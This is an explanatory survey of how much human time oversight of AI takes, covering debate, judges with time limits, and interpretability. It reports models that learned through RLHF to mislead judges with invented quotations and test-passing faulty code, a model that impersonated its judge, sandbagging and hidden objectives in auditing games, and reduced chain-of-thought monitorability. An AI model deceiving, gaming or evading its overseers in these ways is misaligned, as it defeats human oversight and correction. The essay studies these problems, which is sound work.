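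They tried this on pictures of handwritten digits, using a simple image classifier in place of a human judge. The classifier saw six pixels of a picture at a time and decided whether they came from, say, a 7. The conclusion was the majority verdict over as many as 67 million of these glimpses. The checker typically consulted the classifier only about 76 times, and the chance of accepting a wrong conclusion was less than one in a trillion. A human judge who took a minute per glimpse would have needed about an hour and a quarter instead of more than 500 working years.

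This is the most encouraging figure in this line of research, but the task was unusually suitable because it was a single vote with a comfortable majority. In the ten-level argument above, someone could overturn the conclusion by changing 17 of the 99 subclaims at each level, which is only one in 45 million of the claims at the bottom. A random sample would need tens of millions of judgements to find one. Rewinding also fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the checker doesn't reset, and many AI agents could do this by writing to files or sending messages.

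Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer to make conclusions more robust. As with the votes on the Towers of Hanoi, this helps only where most answers are right, and UK AISI warns that human judges tend to share biases.

### Judging a sample during training

Developers would mostly use debate to train models, which doesn't require a person to judge every case. In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested having people judge some of the debates and training another model to predict how people would judge the rest. The predictor can be weaker than the debaters if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Developers can test the predictor by comparing its verdict with a person's on the same debate.

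Brown-Cohen and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2023. When a debater's argument depends on what a person would say, the debater predicts the answer, which takes computing power. Only the judge's own questions take human time. After training, the debate still runs but people no longer judge it, and users rely on Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

Training doesn't need a person to make all million judgements for each claim, but a small sample isn't enough by itself. If Alice can spread her errors so thinly that a random debate exposes her only once in a million, people who judge 10,000 debates have a 99% chance of never seeing her lose. In that case she would get the same reward for lying as for honesty, so training wouldn't correct her. Either Bob has to find the errors before the person looks, or the predictor has to judge the remaining debates accurately enough to detect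 them.

Existing theorems mostly assume that the debaters already know how the judge decides. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study how debaters could learn this from verdicts alone, since the debaters never see the correct answers. The paper describes a case in which two debaters who try to beat each other never learn the right answers, while two who cooperate to get useful verdicts from the judge learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

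Lechner and colleagues also find that learning from debate can be very sensitive to the judge's errors. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, 100 wrong labels cause 100 mistakes plus a number that grows more slowly, so in the long run the learner's error rate falls to about that of the labels. For debate, they construct problems in which each misjudged round causes many mistakes. If a learner could master a problem after 20 mistakes with a perfect judge, 100 misjudged rounds can lead to roughly 2,000 wrong answers, and the learner's error rate may never fall to the judge's. These are worst cases, and real tasks may be less sensitive to errors. But they mean that a judge who is right 99% of the time could still train a model that is wrong much more than 1% of the time. If she judges more debates by spending less time on each, the extra verdicts may not make up for the extra errors.

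## How well do people judge AI work when they have only minutes?

In some theorems about debate, a person's judgement is correct by definition. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead assumes that the person checking may make mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Both rates are facts about people, so no theorem can provide them, and someone has to supply them for each use. Researchers usually estimate the two together by giving people work whose correctness is known and counting the wrong verdicts.

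### Training a model on hurried approval

Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards a model for work that people approve of. People can't rate every output, so developers use an automatic reward that imitates human ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge a model's work before and after RLHF. The models were small and are long out of date, but the experiment is still one of the most informative about judges with a time limit.

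In one task, the model chose between two answers to a reading comprehension question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, so a judge reading 250 words a minute had time for about a fifth of a passage. In the other task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests.

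The correct answers and the program tests were both prepared without a time limit. Groups of three to five readers decided the answers to the comprehension questions. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem, with an average of 34 tests per problem.

| Task, and what the training rewarded | Time limit | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
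|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: arguments that earlier judges of this task would accept | 3 minutes | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Reading: answers that users of a chatbot site would prefer | 3 minutes | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programs: passing two simple tests | 10 minutes | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

The training raised the judges' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the model was right. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance.

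Haste can explain why the judges were wrong about a third of the time or more before the training. It can't explain the increase in errors afterward, because the limits of three and ten minutes didn't change. The judges also didn't put in less effort after the training. They didn't know which version of the model they were judging, and they used the full three minutes on the reading questions for both. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

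In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that judges wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all simple, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. After training, its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a judge wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. Its code also became harder to read, so judges had to rely on testing even more. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judges tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

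The time limit left the judges with only a few simple tests, and training then produced programs whose faults those tests didn't reveal. A developer who measured the judges' error rate before training and assumed it would stay the same would have badly underestimated how often they erred afterwards.

The reading results fit this account less well. The reward in the table's first row imitated people who had no time limit, so the model learned to persuade unhurried readers rather than hurried judges in particular. The same arguments also worked on people who had three minutes. Some contained made-up evidence. In one about academic journals, the trained model invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the judge cited those statistics in agreeing with it. Someone who had read the whole passage could have noticed that the statistics weren't in it.

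### Deferring to a system that is usually right

Those models were wrong often enough to make a sensible judge suspicious. Better models create a different problem, because a judge who knows that a system is usually right can score well by agreeing with it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person guessed an answer, discussed the question with an early chatbot, and answered again, spending about seven minutes per question. They knew that the chatbot was right most of the time. In earlier testing, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

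The participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after the discussion. If they had skipped the discussion and accepted the chatbot's original answers, they would have scored 75%.

The chatbot's original answer was wrong in 192 cases, one per person, and the participants got 72 of these right. In 20 of the 72, the chatbot had simply given the right answer this time. In 40, about a fifth of the 192, the participant caught the chatbot contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. The overall score of 71% implies that participants also rejected roughly 100 of the chatbot's 576 correct answers.

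Recchia and colleagues showed half the participants the chatbot's arguments for both answers before the discussion. These participants did better than the others when the chatbot was wrong, but not significantly better overall. Offering a bonus for good questioning had no significant effect either.

A score of 75% would be a misleading target for oversight, because someone who always agrees with the system gets 75% and catches none of its errors. The participants scored lower but caught some errors, so they were the better overseers if missed errors do much more harm than false alarms. A claim about a time-limited judge therefore needs at least two error rates, one for accepting bad work and one for rejecting good work.

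### Debates with human judges

In these experiments, one AI system supplied both the answer and most of the help in checking it. Debate adds a second system with an incentive to object. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report that early tests of debate had mixed results. In 2022, debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer questions about the same kind of passages that Wen and colleagues used. In later experiments where the debaters could see a text hidden from the judges, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Without a hidden text, the benefits were inconsistent.

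Carro and colleagues tested debate without hiding any text. They wrote pairs of claims about ten scientific and technological topics, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, the true claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded research into them and then gave up. Judges with no expertise picked a claim, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again.

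This experiment limited words rather than minutes. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so a whole debate was at most about 600 words and took less than two and a half minutes to read. Of the 507 people in five experiments, 92 judged a debate alone and then answered the question it was about. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 judges) to 57.6% (53 judges). Nineteen switched from the wrong claim to the right one, and four switched the other way.

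That ratio is encouraging because it suggests that the truth had a real advantage in these debates. But the final accuracy is low. If all 92 judges had decided by tossing a coin, at least 53 would have been right about 9% of the time. The judges also started below 50%, partly because the study's design made wrong answers more likely. Each false claim fitted a broader misconception, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and Carro and colleagues balanced the sample so that about half the judges held that misconception. Most of the improvement came from these judges, whose accuracy rose from 20% to 44%.

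A single adviser didn't help. Eighty other judges questioned one copy of the model, which argued for the false claim in half the sessions. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be chance, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Confidence rose less among debate judges, from 58 to 68. It is harder to say how much better debate was for accuracy, because debate judges started ten points below the single-adviser group and had more room to improve. They finished nine points above that group, which could easily be luck in groups of this size.

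These judges' verdicts can be made more accurate, but only by using more people per verdict or leaving many cases undecided. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges of a debate into threes and took a majority vote, accuracy after the debate was 62.5%. Giving more weight to the confident judges in each group raised it to 65.3%. An overseer could also keep only the verdicts that judges felt sure of. Verdicts given with confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but keeping only those left more than 70% of the cases undecided.

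### AI judges

If people lack the time to judge debates, another AI system could judge them instead. Carro and colleagues tried this with the same debates, and the weaker AI judges mostly didn't benefit. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. All three small open models got worse, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 72.3% to 47.5%.

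To imitate people's misconceptions, Carro and colleagues instructed the models in other runs to hold either the true or the false general belief about each topic. GPT-4o then gained seven points from the debates and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten, while the other three commercial models showed no significant improvement. Increasing the panel from three AI judges to seven didn't reliably help. When all the judges were copies of one model, those in the minority often switched to the majority's answer, and they seemed to do so more often when they had been right.

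Without an implanted belief, all five commercial models were right between 79% and 96% of the time after the debate, while people were right 58% of the time, although the paper's title could suggest that people are the better judges. The models probably knew most of the facts already, as Carro and colleagues point out, so they had little to learn from the debates. The experiment is better evidence about who learns from a debate than about who should judge one.

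The judge's capability also seems to matter. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate beats a single adviser only when the AI judge is above some threshold of capability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in 14 of 20 combinations of models and formats, at least 70% of the judge's errors were approvals of wrong answers, which are usually the worse kind of error for oversight.

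### Judge hacking

Random errors by a judge do limited harm in training because they tend to cancel out over many verdicts. Systematic errors are more dangerous because they are predictable, so a debater can learn to cause them, which researchers call *judge hacking*. According to Carro and colleagues, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata showed in 2026 that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argued that diverse juries might reduce the risk. A shortage of time can cause systematic errors. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists limited attention among the reasons that people introduce them into training. For instance, if every hurried judge skips the appendix, a debater can learn to hide mistakes there.

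So far, the most detailed evidence comes from AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style maths problems, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. With no opponent, the model learned to fool the judge, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. It began adding commentary to its answers that impersonated the judge or an opposing debater, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

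Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to also act as a critic that wins when the judge rejects the solution. This largely prevented the hacking. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the training used the true answers. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. Developers couldn't tell when to stop training on a task where nobody knows the true answers, so it matters that training for too long does little harm.

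But the critic could hack the judge too. In early runs with no length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right, because the judge was biased towards wordy arguments. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think judge hacking is probably the default in debate training when nothing restricts the debaters.

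A 100-word limit suits a human judge in a hurry, and Carro and colleagues chose the same limit to hold people's attention, but it has a drawback in both cases. Kenton and colleagues say it can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error clearly. They also found that noticing an error and explaining it are separate skills. When they trained the critic on the true answers, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. So even a critic that knows where the flaw is may be unable to show it to a judge in 100 words.

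*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) proposes a different defence for an AI judge working without a debate, which is to commit to its own answer before using the one it is judging. This makes it harder to talk the judge into a wrong answer, but people would need much more time to follow the same rule. The readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment would have needed 15 minutes for the passage before looking at the model's argument, five times as long as they had. The rule also assumes that the judge can do the task, while scalable oversight is meant for tasks the judge can't do.

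### Four minutes a case

Outside the laboratory, some people already have only minutes to check long documents. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 requests a year from creditors for default judgments, which are rulings in the creditor's favor when the debtor doesn't respond. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, estimate that the court's attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each request, checking more than a dozen legal requirements. A case file averages about 55 pages, which leaves about four seconds per page.

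Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the judgment. The court should have refused 4% of them outright, for reasons such as a debt too old to sue over. In another 10%, the amount should have been lower, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first. The audit doesn't show how many of these errors were due to the court's short reviews, because there is no matching set of cases that the court reviewed slowly. To find the errors, three trained law students reviewed each case independently, taking 14.1 minutes each on average, and the majority view counted as correct. That is about 42 minutes of work per case, more than ten times the court's four minutes.

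They then built an AI assistant that checks each requirement and quotes the lines it relied on, and tested it with 66 law students. On the average requirement, students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than students without it. The gains were largest on requirements that involved searching through many documents, where the assistant cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%.

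It may have worked partly because many of the requirements are for something specific in the file, such as a signed declaration or the date of the last payment. If the assistant finds the date, it can quote the line, and the reviewer can confirm it in seconds. If it finds nothing, it flags the case for a person, so overlooking something in the file wastes some time but doesn't let a bad case through. This kind of review is easier than checking a long contract for a missing clause.

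The students had more time and resources than the court's attorneys do, so the study doesn't show how accurate anyone would be with the assistant and only four minutes. If the assistant cut the 14.1 minutes that a careful review takes by the same 25.9%, the review would still take about ten and a half minutes. For 30,000 cases, that is roughly 5,200 hours a year, compared with 2,000 at four minutes per case. Even with the assistant, the court would need to hire more people or accept a quicker check.

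### Would more time help?

Each of these experiments measured judges' accuracy under a single time limit, and their tasks differed, so comparing them can't show how quickly errors fall as judges get more time, or whether they fall at all. The most direct test would be to give some judges three minutes and others thirty on the same work.

Some indirect evidence is hopeful. Readers with no time limit had settled the questions that Wen and colleagues' judges often got wrong in three minutes, although each question took several readers. Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true measure of correctness, which for programs meant the full set of tests. These models became better at the task, and when they were wrong, they misled the judges far less often. The check used in this training was more thorough than the judges' own, but it was automatic, and it isn't clear how much of the benefit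 a person with an extra half hour could provide.

Kenton and colleagues similarly restricted an AI judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, which is roughly like cutting a person's thinking time. The model then learned to hack the judge faster. Letting the first debater reply to the critic's objections brought accuracy almost back to the level of an ordinary debate with the stronger judge. Perhaps a person with little time to think could also do better with one more round of argument, if she has time to read it.

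Other evidence suggests that people can spend extra time without becoming more accurate. In one of Carro and colleagues' experiments, judges discussed the question for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched an AI system's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment and found that people who exchanged more than one message with a chatbot about a factual question were less likely to get it right. This last result may only mean that people talk longer about harder questions.

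Extra time seems to help more when people spend it on independent evidence, such as the original passage or more tests, than on more discussion, but independent evidence isn't always enough. The people who searched online had it too, but they may have looked mainly for support for an answer they already believed, which is the confirmation bias in the paper's title. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision, and only one of them, limited attention and throughput, is directly about time. An hour may not be enough to correct a judge's bias or supply the expertise they lack.

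An experiment that varied the judges' time would also have to vary what the model was trained on. Suppose a model is trained on verdicts reached in ten minutes, and judges who get an hour then catch most of its errors. Developers might conclude that an hour is enough and train the next model on verdicts reached in an hour. That model would get practice at passing an hour of checking, just as Wen and colleagues' model got practice at passing simple tests, and the judges' error rate could rise again. The hour-long checks might be more useful as an occasional audit whose verdicts are never used for training.

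## How long does it take a person to understand what a neural network does?

The judges in those experiments saw only what a model had written, and training can make a model's writing misleading. Interpretability researchers look inside the model instead. A neural network stores what it has learned in its *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of the model can read every one. But the parameters are hard to understand because there are so many of them and a single one means almost nothing by itself.

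### Stepping through the calculation

The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton included a time limit in his definition of a transparent model. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), he suggests that to fully understand a model, a person should be able to work through every calculation behind a prediction, using the input and the parameters, in "reasonable" time. Researchers call this property *simulatability*.

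Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective. He also notes that the time could be how long it takes to go through the whole model or to follow one prediction. These times can differ greatly for a decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. A tree that asks 20 questions to reach each answer can contain about a million different questions. At a second per question, following one prediction takes 20 seconds, while reading the whole tree takes about seven weeks of full-time work.

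Very few models are simple enough for a person to grasp all at once. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) puts the limit for a person of normal cognition at a linear regression with two variables, or a decision tree with two levels of questions and four possible answers. Researchers still apply this standard to small models. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable in this sense.

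The largest language models have trillions of parameters. Reading one trillion parameters at one per second, without sleeping, would take about 31,700 years. Some models use only part of the network for each word, but if that part had 50 billion parameters, working out one word by hand at the same rate would still take about 1,600 years.

So nobody will understand these models by reading their weights, but someone might still find a shorter description. Adding up every whole number from 1 to a trillion, one per second, would also take 31,700 years, yet anyone who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 can get the answer in a minute or two. A trained network may not have such a convenient description, but its number of parameters doesn't rule one out.

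Researchers can test a description of a model by checking whether it helps people predict what the model does. *ConSim* (2025) lays out the usual procedure. A participant learns what the task is and may get an explanation of the model, then studies some examples with the model's outputs, and finally predicts its outputs on new examples. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested five explanation methods with people in this way, and only two clearly helped, each in one setting. LIME, which approximates a model near a particular input with a simpler model, helped with data in tables. A method that compares inputs with typical examples helped people predict what the model would do if the input changed.

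The participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones would help. Anyone measuring how long it takes to understand a model should therefore time people until they can predict its behaviour, because they may feel that they understand it much sooner.

### Tracing one prompt

Some researchers look for a shorter description of what the model does on one particular prompt. They try to find a *circuit*, a part of the network that produces a particular behaviour. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), researchers at Anthropic describe a method that works roughly like this:

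1. They train a *replacement model*, which imitates the original but swaps its blocks of neurons for a more interpretable component called a cross-layer transcoder. This component represents the computation with *features*, units that often correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas.
2. They run the replacement model on a prompt and record how strongly the active features influence each other and the output. The result is a diagram called an *attribution graph*.
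3. A person examines what activates each feature, labels it, and works out how the model got from the prompt to its answer.
4. She tests her account by changing features inside the model and seeing whether the output changes as she expects.

For example, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, Claude answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that Claude was using an intermediate step and hadn't simply memorised the answer.

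Computers do the first two steps, and a person does most of the work in the other two. In March 2025, Anthropic said that understanding the circuits took "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts with only tens of words. When Anthropic later released tools for tracing circuits in other companies' models, it included graphs that its own researchers hadn't analysed yet, which suggests that producing the graphs was easier than finding time to analyse them.

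If each prompt takes three hours, ten thousand prompts would take 30,000 hours, or 15 working years. Ten thousand prompts is a small sample of what people ask a popular model.

If a 30-word prompt takes three hours to understand, 5,000 words of a model's reasoning would take 500 hours, or three months of full-time work. The real figure could be higher because later words can depend on any of the earlier ones. Anthropic said that to handle the thousands of words models write when they reason, it would have to improve both the method and the way people make sense of the results, perhaps with help from AI.

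Even after those hours, the explanation is incomplete. Anthropic said that even on short, simple prompts, the method captured only a fraction of the computation, and that some of what it showed might come from the tools rather than the model. A person who spends three hours on the Dallas prompt learns about one route to one answer, but not whether the model would take it if the question were in French.

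Newer tools may cut the time per prompt. One of them, the Jacobian lens, translates the activity at each layer into words by estimating how small changes inside the network would affect what comes later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* in October that an improved version more reliably picks out the intermediate concepts a model uses when it reasons, though they asked readers to treat this as an early result. A person can read a list of words in seconds, but if the list contains "Texas", she learns only that the model represented Texas. She would still have to run a test to find out whether the answer depended on it.

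### Learning what every neuron does

Another approach is to learn what the parts of the network do in general, so that nobody has to start again with each prompt. For years this looked hopeless, because most neurons each seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with fewer neurons than concepts to represent uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

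In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that he and others misread the evidence. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the circuit that introduced researchers to superposition. He now thinks that most neurons have one main function and acquire related ones as they develop. One neuron first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages might well conclude that the neuron was a random mixture.

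In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the two directions in which a neuron can respond) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7% of an older model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He warns that the new percentages depend on what counts as one job rather than two.

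This is a big improvement if it holds up, but at a minute per neuron, a person would still need more than eight working years to get through a large model with a million neurons. If 3% remained unexplained, that would leave 30,000 neurons, and it would be a mistake to assume they were harmless.

A minute may not be enough to understand a neuron, either. Cammarata describes one that responds to text about the Titanic but also seemed to have unrelated functions. Closer study showed that it was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. The labelling tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text.

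Someone can know what each neuron responds to without knowing what the network will do. Cammarata therefore wants researchers to study circuits as well, using AI agents to run many of the experiments. He says an improved version of an old image classifier is the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands, after "many months" of work on neurons and circuits.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised this work but went back to the reasons people gave for starting the field. They wanted to anticipate problematic behaviour before anyone saw it, including in situations unlike the training data. Labels based on ordinary text are weaker evidence about those situations. For instance, the forum post reports Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model increased its average prediction error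 by only 2.9%. That would let a person ignore most of the activity when she wants to explain typical behaviour. But a backdoor that activates once in a billion words adds almost nothing to the average error, so she could ignore it too.

### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

A person can read a circuit of 20 neurons much faster than one of 20,000, so researchers want to find the smallest circuit that explains a behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that finding it is hard for a computer in the worst case, even in multi-layer perceptrons, which are simple networks that also serve as components of language models.

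In one version of the problem, a computer must find a circuit, no larger than a given size, that produces a network's output on one input with all the other neurons removed. The computer can easily check a proposed circuit by running it. But a network of 1,000 neurons contains about 3 × 10^41 sets of 20 neurons, which is too many to try. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. It stays hard even for networks with few layers, and under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size.

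The problem gets harder if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. Even checking a proposed circuit may then be impractical, because a network with just 100 yes-or-no inputs can receive about 10^30 combinations. This version of the problem belongs to a class that complexity theorists believe is harder than NP. Adolfi and colleagues think the difference partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the model on the examples researchers tried but fails on others.

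They also found an easier problem that is still useful, which is to find a *quasi-minimal* circuit. Such a circuit reproduces the output on a given input and contains at least one neuron that the researcher knows is essential to it. If a computer deletes a network's million neurons one at a time in a fixed order, at least one deletion must break the output, because the whole network gives the right output and an empty one presumably doesn't. To find such a breaking point, the computer can test the network with the first half of the neurons deleted. If the output is still right, there is a breaking point in the second half of the order, and if not, there is one in the first half. Repeating this halving locates a breaking point in about 20 tests.

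A person may still have a lot to read after the computer finishes its search. If the breaking point comes after 400,000 deletions, the circuit still has 600,000 neurons. At a minute each, reading it would take five working years. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the search can favour smaller circuits but can't guarantee finding one. An existing tool, which removes components one at a time when doing so has little effect, seems to solve this easier problem. They suggest that this is why it finds interesting circuits that often contain superfluous parts.

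These proofs cover the worst networks anyone could construct, so they don't rule out people understanding trained networks, which may be easier. Cammarata's claim that neurons are mostly clean also suggests that trained networks are easier, although he argues from different evidence. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this possibility, but in 2025 they thought the experimental evidence was against it. Engineers might also translate the single-input version into satisfiability problems and use existing programs that solve very large instances of those. Researchers are still looking for useful special cases even though the general problem is hard. For example, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

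More importantly for time budgets, the proofs are about how long a computer takes to find a circuit, not how long a person takes to understand it. A computer could take a month to find a circuit that a person understands in ten minutes, and that would often be worthwhile for oversight.

### Reading what the model writes down

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person can read this *chain of thought* without any special tools. Reading it is by far the fastest way to get some idea of how a model reached its answer. At 250 words a minute, a person can read 5,000 words in 20 minutes, compared with three months at the circuit-tracing rate.

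Ten thousand such records would take one person about 20 months to read. If a service handled a million requests a day and each produced 5,000 words, it would need nearly 42,000 full-time readers to read all the output.

Lines that are harmless on their own can also be harmful together, like the three software changes that let anyone log in without a password. Suppose an AI agent writes that it will assume last night's backup worked, and 4,000 words later that it is deleting the original files to free up space. A reader who has forgotten the first line won't see anything wrong with the second. Going back to check every assumption behind every action would take her more than 20 minutes.

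We also have less reason than before to expect models to write down their important reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic's interpretability team writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He adds that OpenAI reported its GPT-6 Astra to be less monitorable through its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither finding means that written reasoning has become useless. But if models write down less of their reasoning, people could get through the records faster while learning less from them, so reading time alone would be a misleading measure of progress.

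Lindsey gives this as a reason to develop monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Such monitors could flag a small number of cases for people to examine, though people would depend on the monitors not to miss anything.

### Searching for a planted fault

An *auditing game* can measure how long people take to find something wrong with a model. One group trains a model to have a hidden fault, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. Because the first group knows the fault, it can tell whether the others found it. If the game also has a deadline, the result is a budgeted claim about whether the teams can find the fault in that time.

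Anthropic researchers, including Samuel Marks and Johannes Treutlein, did this in 2025 with a language model that had a hidden objective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applied the format to *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Sandbagging is hard for auditors to detect because a model hiding an ability can produce the same wrong answers as one that lacks it.

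Success rates from these games are imprecise because the games usually involve few teams. Suppose five teams each get two days and four of them find the fault. The success rate is 80%, but the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. The teams also know that they are playing a game, and an auditor who knows there is a fault will keep looking until she finds it, while one who is examining an ordinary model has to decide when to give up. The organisers would also need to include some models without planted faults to measure false alarms.

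Even a large game with all these precautions would measure only how quickly people find the kinds of faults that other people think to plant. A real fault may be subtler, or it may be obvious once someone looks in the right place. The games are still worth taking seriously, because most interpretability results are produced without a deadline.

In 2026, Lindsey's team also helped to investigate incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during security tests. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Slow methods suit this work because there are few incidents and each one matters. Ten incidents at 100 hours each would take one person half a working year. But the investigators have the advantage of already knowing that something went wrong, and roughly when.

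### Complete or partial understanding

Two of the best-known interpretability teams have stopped making complete understanding their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific safety problems on which they could measure progress. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model could tell that it was in a test, in which simple steering (pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction) had worked better than more complex methods.

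Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey says the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

This makes sense if time is short. A team that wants to know whether a model recognises a test doesn't have to explain how the same model writes poetry. But the most dangerous behaviour may be one nobody has thought to ask about. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also objected that this kind of reasoning steers people away from scientific contributions that come from open-ended curiosity. If researchers had asked only practical questions in 2019, they might never have looked at individual neurons.

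Paul Christiano is still pursuing something close to complete understanding. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he explains why he has returned to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that aims to find mechanistic explanations of how networks behave. The first of his two bets is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because when mathematicians and physicists find a surprising regularity, they nearly always explain it in the end. If physicists can't explain something, he says, "they will throw grad students at it until it makes sense". On this view, people could in principle explain how GPT-5.6 works.

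The second bet is that finding these explanations is tractable. Christiano hopes that explaining a behaviour isn't much harder than finding it. If so, an automated search like the one that trained the network could also find the explanation. He gives this less than even odds, and he thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete.

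Few people clearly distinguish the claim that humans can understand a neural network in principle from the claim that they can do so in the time available. Physicists' success with graduate students supports the first claim but provides little evidence for the second, because the students could take as long as they needed. Christiano expects that if current safety methods fail, researchers will have months or years to find new ones, and probably not decades.

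The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan also doesn't require a person to read the whole explanation. Computers would find it and use it to predict how the model will behave in new situations, and those predictions would guide training. This avoids the reading time, but the explanation still has to be the right one. An earlier ARC post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, gives the example of a model that predicts a camera will show a smiling face. It might predict this because someone will be standing there smiling, or because someone will tamper with the camera to show a picture of a face. Even a short explanation would be useless for safety if it didn't distinguish the two.

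Pessimists worry that any method researchers develop now will fail when it matters, because more capable systems may represent information differently or keep it outside the network, for instance in notes. Christiano has replied that if a plan depends on understanding a model's internals, researchers can test whether they can understand the internals of models that aren't yet dangerous. He also asks why a change that breaks their tools would come just when models become dangerous. If such changes happen often, researchers can study them beforehand.

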